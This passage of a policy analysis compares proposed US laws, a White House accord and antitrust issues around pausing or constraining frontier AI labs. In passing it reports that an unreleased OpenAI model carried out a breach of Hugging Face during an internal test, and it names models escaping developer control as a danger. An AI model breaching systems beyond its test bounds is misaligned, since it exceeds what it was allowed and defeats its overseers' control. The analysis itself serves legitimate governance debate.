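Under most of these proposals, an official could exempt a lab without a formal waiver by doing nothing. If the commerce secretary issues no emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, or never goes to a judge under Anthropic's draft, the lab can carry on. The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the lab, which can't release a model without approval. NASA's managers reversed a similar burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch. The drawback of licensing is that an overworked or hostile regulator could hold up a harmless model by not answering.

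The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these designs. An unreleased OpenAI model carried it out during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

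The FRONTIER Act would probably have made the breach reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. But the government could suspend work only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach probably did not meet that standard, so the government might have known about it without being able to suspend the work.

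The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering such a case, because government evaluators inside the lab would test models before internal use. But the breach happened during testing, so the evaluators would also have had to check the test environment. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and labs released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

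Anthropic's draft bill would make it hardest for the government to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to stop one, and only through a federal judge in Washington and if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In June, the government took two Anthropic models offline without going to court, which the draft would not have allowed.

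After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, and a judge does protect against officials who act out of spite. But a judge may need days or weeks to understand the evidence, and a dangerous model can cause harm in that time. In other fields, a common compromise is to let officials act at once but require them to justify the order to a court soon afterwards.

Passing any of these bills will be hard. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). From January the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,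 Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill that every Democrat supported would therefore still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

### Whether the rule also binds rivals

A rule that binds only one lab lets the others take its place, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House in which they all made the same promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they will maintain internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. They agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board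 review by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing." The signatories agree to organize themselves in similar ways, but none has to stop if an auditor finds a problem, so a lab could comply fully and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

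Amodei has proposed a stricter common rule, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The rule would slow labs only slightly while AI adds little to research, and more as AI speeds up its own development. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did, a 90-day wait delays the lab by 15 days, because the researchers could have done the same work in 75 days with the new model. If the new model doubles their speed, the lab loses 45 days. If a lab finished a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean its researchers were always using the previous generation.

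Such a wait would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see what a lab's staff do with an unreleased model. A lab might also call a new model an update to an old one to avoid the wait. Enforcement would probably require evaluators inside every lab and someone outside the labs to decide what counts as a new model.

Limits on AI capabilities are more ambitious. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, or limit inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future."

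A growth limit needs a measurement that labs and regulators accept, and the record so far is discouraging. Anthropic has changed its definition of dramatically faster AI progress several times, and METR disagreed with the company about how fast its development was accelerating. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap on it would not stop progress that comes from better methods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warn that a cap could also leave labs with less to spend on safety.

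If Congress does not act, rival labs could agree on limits, but US antitrust law makes that risky. It prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint decision to slow down resembles an agreement to produce less. Good intentions are a poor defense, as an engineers' society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A lab may still slow down, even if others do the same, as long as they have not agreed to it.

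In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the accord could raise similar concerns because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards."

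An antitrust waiver would let companies talk frankly, but they could use the talks to delay products that would have lowered prices or to set standards that only they can meet. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to get but would not fully protect the labs. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue. A law ordering every lab to wait would largely avoid the problem because the labs would not need to agree on anything.

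But large companies may shape such a law to suit themselves. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, point to facial recognition. Advocates wanted to ban police use, but Washington state passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional. Brennan, Kak and Myers West fear a weak federal AI law that blocks stronger state ones. In June 2026, a draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than no law because of the restriction.

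Lawmakers have since moved away from overriding stronger state laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would do so, and Amodei now says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. A federal minimum makes regulatory capture less damaging, because a lobbyist who weakens the federal law still faces the laws of California and New York.

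Other critics worry that common rules protect the biggest companies from competition. TheBlaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than newcomers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* makes a similar point about OpenAI's call for mandatory testing, which could also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The FRONTIER Act's size cutoffs partly answer this objection. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a framework, so a small startup would face few of the Act's costs.

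Even a strong American law would leave foreign labs free to continue. Amodei favors tighter controls on selling chips to China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. thezvi believes the lead is even larger than Amodei suggests. If they are right, American labs can wait a few months without losing their lead. If the lead is small, the same rule could let a less careful developer get ahead, and a government that feared this would probably start granting exceptions.

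### Whether the developer pays before the pressure comes

Skipping a safeguard is tempting only if it saves something. In the worked game with two labs, a lab gains by skipping only if doing so raises its chance of winning above 70%. If most of the safeguard's cost is a secure computing cluster that both labs have already built, skipping the remaining steps might raise that chance only to 60%. Both labs would then keep the safeguard without any law or penalty.

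This moves the temptation to bypass the safeguard earlier, to when the lab decides whether to build the cluster. That is probably a better time to face it, because the lab has no finished model waiting for release, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when they do not yet know who is ahead. A regulator can also inspect a cluster more easily than it can verify a promise.

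OpenAI's experience fits this reasoning. It promised its Superalignment team a share of its computing power over several years and reportedly never delivered it. By contrast, once it had rebuilt its research environments after the Hugging Face breach, going back to the old ones would have saved it little. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to work the same way, by setting dates for security projects before a model needs them. Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals just because it has missed them, but the goals are not binding.

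Money spent early on safeguards can go to the wrong ones. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and a lab that spends a year defending against one kind of attack may then face a different kind. Early spending therefore makes more sense for protections that almost any dangerous model would need, such as secure storage for weights, isolated test environments and monitoring. Defenses against the most capable state hackers take so long to build that a lab has to start on them well before it has a model that needs them.

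A law could also make developers put up money in advance. American coal companies must post a bond for restoring the land before they get a permit to mine it. A lab could deposit a large sum and forfeit it if it used a model before an outside body had confirmed its safeguards. Enforcement would not depend on suing the lab or catching it lying about its intentions, and the lab would get the money back only by meeting the conditions. No bill in the table is known to include such a bond, and someone would still have to decide whether the lab had met the conditions.

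### Which designs have faced pressure

| Design | Test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board that can dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI, November 2023 | Staff and Microsoft reversed the decision within five days |
| Outside reviewers whom a lab invites | METR at Anthropic, METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Found serious problems, but the labs controlled access |
| Law that requires a lab to follow its own framework | Complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | No known penalty |
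| Government order to withdraw a model | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic complied, and officials published no standard |
| Trust approval of marginal-risk arguments | None known | – |
| Safety committee that can halt a release | None known | – |
| Auditors and board committees under the accord | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | – |
| Approval before release, common waiting periods, growth limits | Drafts and proposals only | – |

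In the two tests with the clearest results, formal authority mattered less than which side depended on the other. OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff, who could work elsewhere. Anthropic could not keep offering its models in defiance of the US government. A trust, committee or auditor is more like OpenAI's board, so its decisions will probably hold only if employees, investors or a regulator would make them hard to ignore.
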